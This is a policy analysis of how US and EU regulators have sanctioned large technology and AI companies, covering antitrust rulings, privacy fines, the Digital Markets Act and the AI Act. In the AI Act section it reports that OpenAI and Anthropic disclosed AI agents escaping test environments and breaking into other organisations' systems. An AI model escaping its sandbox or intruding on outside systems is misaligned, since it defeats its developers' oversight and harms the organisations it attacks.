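Judge Timothy Kelly approved the settlement in April 2020. He called the alleged conduct "stunning" and said the court might have chosen different remedies after a trial, but that the law required it to defer to the government's decision to settle. He saw no reason to doubt that a trial would have brought in less money. According to EPIC's *Court Approves FTC-Facebook Deal, But Says Data Protection Laws Need Updating* (2020), the court warned that it might defer less if the FTC accused Facebook of breaking the law again.

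The FTC's docket for the case, *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025), shows that in May 2023 the agency proposed to tighten its privacy order against Facebook, one of the strictest it had ever obtained, and stop the company from making money from young people's data. Facebook, by then called Meta, contested the change and got several extensions before it replied in April 2024. In January 2025, 20 months after the proposal, the commissioners issued a decision about their own authority to modify the order.

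### Why these two cases are a poor sample

The investigations of Google and Facebook are well documented because people suspected that the FTC had made mistakes. Journalists re-examined the FTC's 2013 decision to close its Google investigation after Google had become dominant and the Justice Department had sued it. They had much less reason to examine the investigations the FTC closed that year into now-forgotten companies, even if the agency's economists had made equally bad forecasts about them.

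Press coverage can make wrongly closed investigations seem much more common than they are. Suppose an agency closes 100 investigations, 10 of them wrongly. Journalists later examine 8 of the 10 mistakes, because those companies went on to cause trouble, and only 4 of the 90 correct closures. Two-thirds of the closures the public reads about will then be mistakes, although the true share is one in ten. The Google case shows that an agency can close part of an investigation for a reason that turns out to be wrong, but not how often that happens.

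Hindsight adds to the problem. Readers in 2021 knew which of the economists' forecasts had failed, but the commissioners in 2013 had two competing memos and no way to check them. Nobody can test the lawyers' predictions about what a lawsuit would achieve, because the FTC did not bring one.

Facebook's settlement is unusual in the opposite direction. Very few companies under investigation are already bound by an order, face a worldwide scandal and can pay $5 billion from a few months' profit. The disagreement is unusual too. Nobody writes a dissent when all the commissioners agree with their staff that a case should close.

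## Court records: what happened when cases were fought to judgment

If weak law explains why sanctions are rare, federal agencies should often lose in court. Since 2020 they have brought six major cases against Google, Meta (Facebook's parent company), Amazon and Apple. Judges have decided three, and the government won two of them. A fourth ended in a $2.5 billion settlement. But both wins were against Google, and neither led to a fine or a breakup of the company.

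| Case | Opened | Sued | Result | Years to result | Remedy, and status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, search | 2019 | October 2020 | Google lost, August 2024 | 5 | Ban on exclusive contracts, and data sharing; both sides have appealed |
| Google, advertising technology | 2019 | January 2023 | Google lost on most claims, April 2025 | 6 | Duties to deal fairly with rivals; Google is appealing |
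| Meta | 2019 | December 2020 | Meta won, November 2025 | 6 | None; the FTC has appealed |
| Amazon, Prime subscriptions | 2021 | June 2023 | Settled, September 2025 | 4½ | $2.5 billion, and easier cancellation |
| Amazon, antitrust | 2019 | September 2023 | Trial due in March 2027 | Over 7 so far | None yet |
| Apple | 2019 | March 2024 | Awaiting trial | Over 7 so far | None yet |

The opening dates are approximate.

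### Google's two defeats

In the search case, the Justice Department and 11 states accused Google of paying phone makers, mobile carriers and browser companies to make its search engine the exclusive default. The deals were worth more than $26 billion a year, according to PPC Land's *Google files appeal challenging six year search remedies*. Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022, as Vaheesan (2026) notes in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*.

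Being the default search engine is valuable because most people never change the default. A search engine also improves by recording which results people click on, so a rival with few users improves slowly and its results stay worse. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising, partly through contracts like those the FTC had declined to challenge in 2013.

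The department then asked Mehta to make Google sell its Chrome browser and stop paying for default placement. He refused both in September 2025. According to Vaheesan, he thought a ban on payments would harm Apple, Samsung and Verizon, and that AI companies were already threatening Google's position. Instead he banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. The final judgment of December 2025 lasts six years and was due to take effect after 180 days.

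Vaheesan, whose employer filed briefs supporting the government in both Google cases, thinks the remedies are too weak for the offence. Google, which denies the offence, appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to pause the ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026).

The government has appealed too. In its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), the Department of Justice argues that Mehta never determined whether a payment ban was necessary for effective relief. The states say that without one Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). The department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want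 DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They also still disagree about what the existing order requires, and Google complains that the government wants measures Mehta never intended (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

The second case concerned the technology that places advertisements on websites. Google's DFP software manages a publisher's advertising space, and its AdX exchange auctions that space to advertisers. Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had illegally tied the two products by requiring publishers who wanted AdX's bids to use DFP as well. Google held 91% of the market for publisher software like DFP. The government lost one claim, about networks for advertisers, for lack of evidence, according to PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead*.

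The government wanted Google to sell both products, but Brinkema refused to order this in September 2026. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech Business* (Montoya, 2026) describes her reasons: a sale would be complex, rules on Google's conduct could achieve the same result, no buyer had committed, and AI might disrupt the market anyway. Few governments could meet the requirement to have a buyer ready. Interested companies testified that they could not commit before inspecting the business, which is normal for any acquisition. Montoya also thinks Brinkema gave too little weight to evidence that Google had replaced old restrictions with new ones whenever customers objected.

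The order still requires Google to make its products work with those of rivals, share real-time auction data, and stop its AdWords buying tool from favouring its own exchange. The Department of Justice (2026) called this substantial relief and said Google's executives had repeatedly offered new concessions on the witness stand. But the order lasts six years instead of the 15 the government requested, and it exempts DV360, the tool that large advertisers use.

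Both judges considered competition from AI when they chose a remedy, although ChatGPT did not exist when the department sued over search. The slow pace of the case gave Google a new argument against a break-up. It may be a good argument, since a court should fix the market as it is now. But a company can then gain from delay even when it loses the case.

### Meta's victory

The FTC accused Meta of buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 to eliminate competitors. The agency had reviewed both purchases at the time and allowed them. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled that the FTC had to prove Meta had a monopoly now, regardless of its past power, and that the FTC had not done so.

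The case depended on which apps compete with Facebook and Instagram. The FTC counted only services for keeping up with friends and family, such as Snapchat. Boasberg also included TikTok and YouTube, which made Meta's share much too small for a monopoly. MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reports that Meta has told the appeals court that friends' posts make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's. In October, MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reported that the FTC still wants the court to reinstate its lawsuit.

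The FTC's loss to Meta is the clearest support in the federal cases for the weak-law explanation, because the agency had staff, money and political backing under presidents of both parties. But the law was weak mainly because the case came late. Nearly all the states had brought a similar lawsuit, and an appeals court upheld its dismissal in 2023 because they had waited too long after Meta's purchases. The loss also gives some support to the benign explanation, because if TikTok could take so much of Meta's audience, Meta's power may never have been as secure as the FTC believed.

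### The cases still waiting for trial

The FTC alleges in an antitrust case that Amazon illegally maintains monopolies in online superstores and in services for the merchants who sell through them. Eighteen states and Puerto Rico joined the lawsuit. A judge has dismissed some of the claims and scheduled a trial for March 29, 2027, according to the FTC's *Semiannual Federal Court Litigation Status Report* (2026).

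Even if Amazon loses, it would not be sanctioned quickly. In both Google cases, the remedy came at least two years after the first trial began. At that pace, Amazon would face an order in 2029, ten years after the investigation opened.

The Justice Department is suing Apple, claiming that the company restricts apps and accessories to make it harder for iPhone owners to switch to other phones. In June 2025, a judge refused to dismiss the lawsuit. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts three failed attempts by federal agencies to break up large technology companies, with the Amazon and Apple trials still ahead. One failed because the government did not prove its case. In the other two, the government proved its case but still did not get a breakup.

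### Why winning brings so little money

A court that finds an illegal monopoly in a civil federal case can order the company to change its conduct or sell part of its business, but it cannot impose a fine. If an illegal contract earns a company $1 billion a year and the government takes six years to stop it, the company keeps $6 billion unless it is ordered to repay the profits. In Becker's model, the government's case then adds only the cost of the new rules to f, the size of the punishment.

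The government can claim damages for its own losses as a customer, as it did in the advertising case. Google sent a cheque for about $2.3 million before the trial, which removed the need for a jury.

Private plaintiffs can claim three times their losses, and a government victory helps them. In New York, the newspaper companies Gannett and the Daily Mail and a class of website publishers are suing Google over its advertising technology. They have opposed Google's attempt to postpone the trial while it appeals, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*. If they win, the most expensive consequence of the federal investigation will come from a private lawsuit, which counts of government sanctions leave out.

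For decades, the FTC obtained refunds for consumers under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a court for an injunction. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this section does not let courts award money. A lower court had ordered the payday lender in that case to pay $1.27 billion. The FTC can still seek refunds for unfair or deceptive practices under Section 19, but it usually has to win an administrative case first and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

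The FTC sued FleetCor, a fuel-card company, in December 2019. Four months after the *AMG* decision, it asked the court to pause or dismiss the lawsuit so that it could seek refunds through an administrative case, the slower route that *AMG* had left open. The judge refused. The FTC won an injunction in 2023, and an appeals court upheld it in January 2026, over six years after the lawsuit began.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, as with Facebook in 2011, unless the company has also broken a rule or statute that provides for penalties. When the FTC accused Amazon of enrolling people in Prime without their consent and making it hard to cancel, it could seek both fines and refunds because a 2010 law on online subscriptions covered this conduct. Shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken that law by taking customers' payment details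 before disclosing the terms. Amazon settled within days of the trial's start for a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds, without admitting wrongdoing.

The FTC therefore got more money from a dispute over Amazon's subscription buttons and cancellation pages than the Justice Department got from proving two monopolies against Google. The difference comes from the statutes, since few people would argue that the subscription practices did more harm than the monopolies.

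### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. If someone posts a lie about a neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the person who wrote it but generally not Meta. The law does not block federal criminal prosecutions or copyright claims, or protect a company's own false statements.

Supporters of the law say that platforms could not carry millions of posts a day if each one might lead to a lawsuit. But the law can also block an investigator's most obvious case. A state that finds an app showing children dangerous videos cannot sue over the videos alone. It has to show that the company lied about safety or that the product's design caused the harm, and courts disagree about what counts as design and what counts as publishing.

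Section 230 explains none of the results in the table above, because those cases concern the companies' own contracts, purchases and sales practices. It matters much more in cases about harmful content.

### Evidence that the company controls

A company under investigation holds most of the evidence against it. Google set employees' internal chats to delete after 24 hours unless someone chose to save them, and kept doing so when it should have been preserving records. Judge Mehta criticised this but imposed no penalty for it. Google lost the case anyway, but an agency with a weaker case might have needed the missing chats.

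Getting documents can also take years. The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 over harm to young users. Meta was still fighting orders to disclose communications about its internal research on those users in July 2026, when the District's highest court refused to cancel the orders, according to Law360's *Meta Can't Keep Certain Docs Secret In DC Social Media Row*.

The difficulty continues after a judgment. The Justice Department warned Brinkema that Google could adjust its algorithms to favour itself "in ways too difficult to detect", according to ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business but spares it from a breakup* (2026). A sale would largely avoid this problem. The success of an order to treat rivals fairly depends heavily on whether the monitor and technical committee it creates can tell if Google is obeying it.

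### Sanctions won by states, families and authors

Some of the largest payments have come from cases in which the federal government took no part:

| Case | Amount | Scale | What gave the plaintiff leverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas v. Meta, settled July 2024 | $1.4 billion | 0.9% of Meta's 2024 revenue | A state law on facial recognition and other biometric data |
| Texas v. Google, settled May 2025 | $1.375 billion | 0.4% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue | State laws on biometric data and deceptive practices |
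| New Mexico v. Meta, verdict March 2026 | $375 million | 0.2% of Meta's 2025 revenue | A penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation |
| Authors v. Anthropic, settled September 2025 | $1.5 billion | 12% of the $13 billion Anthropic raised that month | Copyright damages of up to $150,000 per work |

Texas accused Meta of using facial recognition on people's photos without their consent. The state's biometric law allows up to $25,000 per violation, so one violation for each of 10 million Texans would total $250 billion. No court would have awarded that much, but Meta could not be sure what a jury would do, and it settled shortly before the trial. Texas also hired private law firms, which reduced the strain on its own staff.

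Texas's settlement with Google covered location tracking, private browsing and biometric data. In 2022, 40 states had settled with Google over location tracking for $391.5 million, less than a third of what Texas later got on its own. The comparison is rough because Texas brought more claims, but it suggests that a strict statute and a credible threat of trial can matter more than the number of states involved.

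The 2026 trials over harm to children tested ways around Section 230. New Mexico's investigators had set up accounts posing as children and recorded what the accounts received, so they did not have to rely on Meta for all their evidence. The state argued that Meta had misled the public about the safety of its products. The jury agreed and imposed the $375 million penalty.

A day later, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and Google's YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had used their products since childhood. Her lawyers blamed features such as endless scrolling rather than the posts themselves. The jury awarded her $6 million, including punitive damages. TikTok and Snap had settled with her before the trial. The sum is tiny for these companies, but thousands of other people and school districts have made similar claims. If 2,000 of them received an average of $1 million, the total would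 be $2 billion. Meta and Google rejected the verdicts, and an appeals court could still decide that Section 230 shields them from liability for these features.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is the only frontier AI company in the table that faced a claim over how it built its AI. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that Anthropic had no right to build a library from millions of pirated copies. The class covered about 482,000 works. Damages would have been about $360 million at the legal minimum of $750 per work and about $72 billion at the maximum. Anthropic settled for roughly $3,000 per work and agreed to destroy the pirated files. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. The settlement covers only past copying, so it doesn't license Anthropic to use the books in future.

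Some large verdicts are not paid quickly. In 2025, a jury awarded $425 million after finding that Google had collected data from mobile users who had tried to block the collection. Google appealed a year later, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026).

### How far this weakens the claim

Large technology companies do sometimes face sanctions. The government has won most of the big federal cases that judges have decided, states have collected billions of dollars, and juries have found against some of the richest companies in the world.

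These cases are much weaker evidence of how often an investigation ends in a sanction. Agencies take their best cases to court, so winning two out of three does not mean they would have won the same share of the cases they closed. The authors and the Los Angeles plaintiff also sued without an investigation by any agency, so their cases count toward how often companies pay for harm, but not toward the share of investigations that succeed.

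The weak-law explanation applies more to sanctions than to proving violations. Existing law was strong enough to prove twice that Google had broken it, but much less effective at making Google pay or give anything up. Where a statute sets a dollar amount for each violation, as in Texas and in copyright law, companies have paid over a billion dollars to avoid a trial.

It is harder to tell whether the sanctions changed the companies' conduct. Alphabet's share price rose 45% in the year after Mehta's remedies ruling, according to ABC News. Enthusiasm for AI explains much of that rise, but investors did not expect the order to do serious damage. The share-of-revenue figures in the table don't settle the question either, because nobody has published what the companies gained from their conduct, as was also the case with Facebook's $5 billion penalty.

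In several cases, the company changed its conduct before it was sanctioned. Facebook announced in November 2021 that it would shut down its facial recognition system for photos, three months before Texas sued. Amazon made Prime easier to cancel shortly before the FTC's lawsuit. Anthropic started buying and scanning printed books in 2024, well before its settlement. These companies may have had other reasons, but each had cause to expect legal trouble, and Facebook had already agreed to pay $650 million in a similar case in Illinois. An investigation that ends without a sanction could also lead a company to change its conduct, and a count of outcomes would miss that.

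A company can reverse a voluntary change more easily than a court-ordered one. Meta began testing facial recognition again in 2024, this time to detect scam advertisements. But companies can also resist orders for years. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reported that in November 2026 Meta was still contesting the FTC's authority over its $5 billion privacy settlement, more than three years after the agency had proposed to tighten it.

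## Comparison with Europe

If a cause of weak enforcement is specifically American, Europe should get different results against the same companies, and it often does. The European Commission, the executive arm of the European Union (EU), has fined Google for conduct that the FTC never sued over, mainly, it seems, because the Commission has legal powers that American agencies lack. But European cases can take a decade, courts have thrown out several very large fines, and European regulators have small staffs and political problems of their own.

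### The same conduct on two continents

In a competition case, the European Commission investigates the company, decides whether it broke the law and sets the fine, which can reach 10% of worldwide annual turnover. The company can then challenge the decision in the EU's General Court, and after that in the Court of Justice. In the American monopoly cases against Google, a judge had to rule before any sanction could be imposed, and the judge could not impose a fine.

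| Conduct | United States | Europe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google favours its own services in search results | FTC closed the inquiry in 2013, after 18 months | €2.42 billion fine in 2017, after 6½ years; upheld in 2021 and 2024 |
| Google's contracts with phone makers | FTC closed the inquiry in 2013; Google lost a later case in 2024, with no fine | €4.34 billion fine in 2018, after 3 years; cut to €4.125 billion in 2022 |
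| Google's advertising technology | Google lost in 2025, after 6 years, with no fine | €2.95 billion fine in 2025, after 4 years |
| Amazon's treatment of other sellers | Trial due in 2027, over 7 years after the investigation opened | Binding commitments in 2022, after 3½ years, with no fine |
| Facebook and Cambridge Analytica | $5 billion settlement in 2019, after 16 months | £500,000 fine in the United Kingdom, then an EU member, in 2018 |

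The search cases are the closest match. The Commission opened its investigation in November 2010, seven months before the FTC did. The Commission cited sudden traffic drops of 85% for some comparison-shopping sites in the United Kingdom and 92% for some in Germany. The FTC had accepted that such losses could be a side effect of a better product. The Commission thought a dominant search engine was abusing its position by promoting its own shopping service and demoting rivals, and the courts agreed.

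The law differed between Europe and the United States, and the facts differed a little too. Google handled over 90% of searches in most European countries but only about two-thirds in the United States at the time, so its dominance was easier to prove in Europe. The European judgments make it harder to argue that the conduct was plainly harmless, but because of these differences they don't show that the FTC would have won in an American court.

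The mobile contracts had almost the opposite outcome. Google eventually lost its American search case because of exclusivity, but in Europe the General Court rejected the part of the Android decision about payments to phone makers and carriers for installing only Google's search engine. The court upheld most of the decision, but it found errors in the Commission's economic analysis and said the Commission should have given Google a hearing on it.

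European courts have rejected other decisions entirely. In 2022 the General Court annulled a €997 million fine on the chip maker Qualcomm and a 2009 fine of €1.06 billion on Intel. In 2024 it annulled a €1.49 billion fine on Google over contracts for search advertising on other companies' websites. Security Affairs' *Google Fined €890M Under EU Digital Markets Act* puts Google's EU competition fines at €10.38 billion in total. The Commission had announced about €12.1 billion, so the courts have removed roughly a seventh. Google has said it will contest the newest fines too. The benign explanation thus has some support in Europe, where agencies sometimes impose sanctions they can't justify.

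### Privacy fines and the Irish bottleneck

Weak law limits penalties in Europe too, and Facebook's penalty over Cambridge Analytica was far smaller there than in the United States. Britain's privacy regulator fined Facebook £500,000, the legal maximum for conduct that took place before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018. Facebook later dropped its appeal and paid without admitting liability. Even under the GDPR, which caps fines at 4% of worldwide turnover, the maximum would have been about $2.2 billion based on Facebook's 2018 revenue, less than half of what the FTC obtained.

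Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU office usually leads the case. For Meta, Google, Apple and TikTok that country is Ireland, whose Data Protection Commission has been slow. In 2013 Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook was sending Europeans' data to the United States, where intelligence agencies could access it. The Irish regulator at first refused to investigate. After two rulings by the Court of Justice, it fined Meta €1.2 billion in May 2023, almost ten years after the complaint. The fine remains the largest under the GDPR and was about 1% of Meta's revenue for 2022.

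A board of regulators from across the EU overruled the Irish regulator, which had not wanted to impose a fine at all. The same board had earlier made it raise a planned fine on Meta's WhatsApp from at most €50 million to €225 million. Ireland's economy depends heavily on the companies its regulator oversees, much as Hungary's depends on German carmakers in Culpepper's example. This may explain the regulator's leniency, although Irish officials might also have read the law more narrowly than their colleagues in good faith. Ireland has a revolving door too. In 2025 its government appointed Niamh Sweeney, a former Facebook lobbyist, as one of three data protection commissioners.

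A large Irish fine can also go unpaid for years, because the regulator cannot collect it until a court confirms it. In 2025 the EU responded to the wider delays with a law that sets deadlines of about 12 to 15 months for cross-border privacy cases, plus an extension for difficult ones. The law doesn't apply until 2027, so nobody knows yet whether regulators will meet the deadlines or simply close more cases.

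### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a face-recognition search engine for police. Regulators in Italy, Greece and France fined it €20 million each in 2022. France added €5.2 million for disobeying its order, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. The fines total nearly €96 million, and Clearview has not complied. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner et al., 2026) attributes this to the company having no office or assets in the EU. The Dutch regulator said it was looking into holding Clearview's directors personally liable.

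American plaintiffs achieved more with a state law. In 2022 Clearview settled a case under Illinois's biometric privacy law by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies in the United States. In 2025 a judge approved a second settlement that gave the people in the photographs a 23% stake in the company, worth an estimated $52 million.

Clearview has ignored several European sanctions that would still appear in a count of formal decisions. Large AI developers could not easily ignore such sanctions, because they have European offices, customers and revenue to lose.

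### The Digital Markets Act

The slow search case was one reason the EU wrote a new kind of law. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), whose main duties took effect in March 2024, lists what the largest platforms, or "gatekeepers", must and must not do. The Commission only has to show that a gatekeeper broke a rule, not that it harmed competition.

The Commission issued the first fines in April 2025, 13 months after opening the cases. It fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million, according to *Trump Administration Threatens Retaliation Over EU's DMA and DSA Enforcement* (2025). Apple had restricted app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and Meta had made users choose between paying and letting it combine their data for advertising. Both companies appealed.

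Google's case began on the same day but took 28 months. On July 23, 2026, the Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search and €430 million for restricting app developers, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The favoured services included shopping, for which the Commission had fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017, and in 2026 it was still telling Google to treat rival shopping sites fairly.

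The new fines total about $1 billion, only 0.3% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue, while the DMA allows up to 10%. Applying Becker's test requires an estimate of what Google gained from the violations, which the Commission's announcement does not give. The orders may matter more than the fines. Google had 60 days to comply or risk further penalties, and it had already begun testing changes to its search page, which the Commission called substantial progress. Google said it would appeal, but it must still comply during the appeal, according to *Google fined €890M in the first Digital Markets Act ruling on self-preferencing*.

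A week earlier, the European Commission had told Google how to share search data with rival search engines and how to give competing AI services equal access to Android features, according to its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). These measures are binding and took about six months to prepare, whereas the American order to share search data came almost five years after the Justice Department sued.

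Companies dispute whether any of this helps Europeans. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby group whose members include Google, Apple and Meta, says the rules have kept companies from launching new services in Europe. In *State of Play on Key Digital Trade Barriers* (2025), CCIA also accuses the Commission of opening new DMA investigations while leaving earlier ones unresolved. This is similar to Cannon's complaint about the SEC. It has some merit, since Google waited 28 months and the DMA's target is 12.

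### Pressure from Washington

American political influence now reaches European cases too. When the European Commission fined Meta in April 2025, the company called the penalty a tariff, and the White House took up the argument, according to *The United States*, an article by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of big companies. In September 2025 the Commission fined Google over its advertising technology, reportedly after holding the fine back for a few days. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had favoured postponing it, according to *Google fine ‘creates uncertainty’ for EU-US trade deal, US Trade Representative says* (2026).

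The threats have since become more specific. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative warned of fees or restrictions on European services, and named Accenture, DHL, Siemens and Spotify as European companies that operate freely in the United States (The Jakarta Post, *US threatens countermeasures on European service providers after EU fines*, 2025). In April 2026 Šefčovič said in an interview that Brussels had agreed to a "digital dialogue" with Washington but could not wipe out its rules (Corlin and Tadeo, *We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US*, 2026). Critics think the talks give Washington a private channel for lobbying.

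After the July 2026 fines, President Trump promised an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. He said the penalties would be "entirely reversed", according to Axios' *Trump escalates EU tech fight with new tariff threat* (2026). The Trade Representative had not begun the formal procedure by July 27, according to TrendForce's *Google fined €890 million by the EU* (2026), and would normally have to publish a notice, take comments and hold hearings before imposing a tariff.

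American critics complain that the DMA singles out American companies, which make up six of the seven gatekeepers. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), from a think tank that Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft support, sets out grounds for a trade case. SOMO replies that any regulator of the largest platforms will mostly pursue American companies, because Americans own those platforms. The number of American gatekeepers is therefore weak evidence of discrimination by itself. Stronger evidence would be a European platform of similar size and power that the Commission had not designated as a gatekeeper.

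The effect of US pressure on the European Commission is unclear. The Commission has kept issuing decisions, which suggests that Washington cannot simply stop it. But the small fines and the 28-month wait are what one would expect if the Commission wanted to enforce its law without starting a trade war. Google's offers to change its products could also explain both.

### The AI Act and its first cases

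Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. It can demand information, evaluate a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Quartz, 2026). The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. A company can be fined just for refusing a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

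The European Commission can fine an AI developer for a first violation, which the FTC could not do in its 2011 case against Facebook. But *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a Commission document, calls technical dialogue with developers the "first tool of choice", with formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Companies may share more in a cooperative setting, but outsiders can't easily see what the dialogue achieves. Culpepper would expect business to do well in such quiet conditions.

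The Commission's AI Office also has few staff. In July 2026 it had 145, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has asked for 38 more in the 2027 budget. A separate EU centre for evaluating models is not expected to open until 2027, so for now the office has the legal power to test the most advanced models but probably limited means of its own to do so.

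The EU began by sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies in August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. OpenAI and Anthropic soon faced closer questions because both had disclosed that AI agents had escaped their test environments over the summer and broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the EU's AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

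On December 4, 2026, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could begin that month or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission had not accused either company of breaking the law.

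The companies may have a good legal defence. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. Some lawyers argue that this covers both incidents because they happened during tests. If they are right, the Commission could regulate a model that a company sells but not a more dangerous one that it is still testing.

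The Act may still apply to the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that they could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues more generally that the Act can apply once a company starts using a system internally, even if it never sells it. The exemption also doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase seems to have been written for deliberate trials outside a laboratory and doesn't clearly cover an agent that reaches the internet by accident. Much may depend on whether the models involved were already on the market.

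If the Commission opened the cases in January 2027 and took as long as it did with Apple and Meta under the DMA, it would decide them in February 2028. It would decide them in May 2029 if it took as long as it did in the Google case. Either company could then appeal, and the courts might need several more years to decide whether the law covered the tests.

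## Investigations of frontier AI companies since 2023

The FTC began investigating OpenAI in July 2023, three years before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act. Since then American agencies have opened several more investigations of frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. None has led to a publicly known fine, judgment or criminal charge, but most began in 2026.

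| Matter | Opened by | Legal basis | Months by December 2026 | Latest known status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: false statements and data security | FTC, July 2023 | Federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices | 41 | No public outcome |
| OpenAI: what it told investors | SEC, reported subpoena in December 2023 | Securities law | 36 | No public outcome |
| OpenAI's restructuring | California and Delaware, late 2024 | Charity law | Ended after about 12 | OpenAI accepted conditions in October 2025 |
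| Companion chatbots, seven companies | FTC, September 2025 | Section 6(b) study | 15 | A study, so it cannot itself end in a sanction |
| xAI's Grok: sexual images | California, January 2026 | State law | 11 | Letter telling xAI to stop; no public sanction |
| OpenAI: Florida State University shooting | Florida, April 2026 | Criminal law on aiding a crime | Over 7 | No public charges |
| Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI | Florida, June 2026 | Consumer protection, negligence and public nuisance | 6 | Request to restrict new models pending in mid-November |
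| OpenAI: user safety and data | 42 states, June 2026 | State investigative powers | 6 | No public outcome |
| OpenAI and Anthropic: safety incidents | FTC, reported in September 2026 | Consumer protection | 2 | Demands for documents sent in October |
| Eight states' lawsuits against OpenAI | October 2026 | State consumer protection laws | Under 2 | Pending |
| Nonprofits' lawsuit against five companies | November 2026 | California's Unfair Competition Law | Under 1 | No ruling |

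Only six of these are investigations into whether a company broke the law: two by the FTC, one by the SEC, California's inquiry into Grok, Florida's criminal inquiry and the inquiry by 42 states. The FTC's chatbot study covers Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

The restructuring review is the only matter in the table with a known result. OpenAI, which was controlled by a nonprofit, wanted to reorganise its business to raise money more easily. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have sued to stop the plan, but they let it proceed on conditions, including that the nonprofit would keep control and that a safety committee could halt the release of a model. Neither office accused OpenAI of breaking the law, so this was hardly a sanction, but it shows that an agency can get concessions more easily from a company that needs its approval.

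### Forty-one months at the FTC

The FTC sent OpenAI a 20-page demand in 2023, asking how it handled false statements that ChatGPT made about real people and about a bug that had let some users see other people's chat titles and payment details. The FTC has not announced a lawsuit, settlement or closure since. If the investigation is still open, it has lasted about five months longer than the average SEC investigation of a listed company, which takes about three years.

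That would not be unusual. The FTC settled with Facebook over Cambridge Analytica after 16 months, but investigated Amazon for about four years before bringing its antitrust case.

On rough assumptions, the FTC's earlier investigation of OpenAI has more likely than not ended without charges. Suppose that investigations end at a steady rate, last three years on average and lead to charges a quarter of the time, as in Solomon and Soltes's fraud cases. Of 100 such investigations, after 41 months about 32 would still be open, 17 would have led to charges and 51 would have closed without any. Charges against OpenAI would be public, so we can rule out those 17, and 51 of the remaining 83 (61%) would have closed. The FTC's new investigation of OpenAI is consistent with the earlier one having ended, though staff could also have combined the two.

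A records request could show whether the FTC's investigation of OpenAI is still open. In March 2025 Merrick Wayne asked the FTC for its file on the company (*FTC Investigation of OpenAI*, 2025). The request may not cover the relevant records, because it asked for those about "anticompetitive practices" and the FTC's 2023 demand concerned consumer protection. The FTC acknowledged the request and sent an update, but the update's contents are not public. Even a refusal could be informative, because one legal ground for withholding investigative files applies only while enforcement is pending or in prospect.

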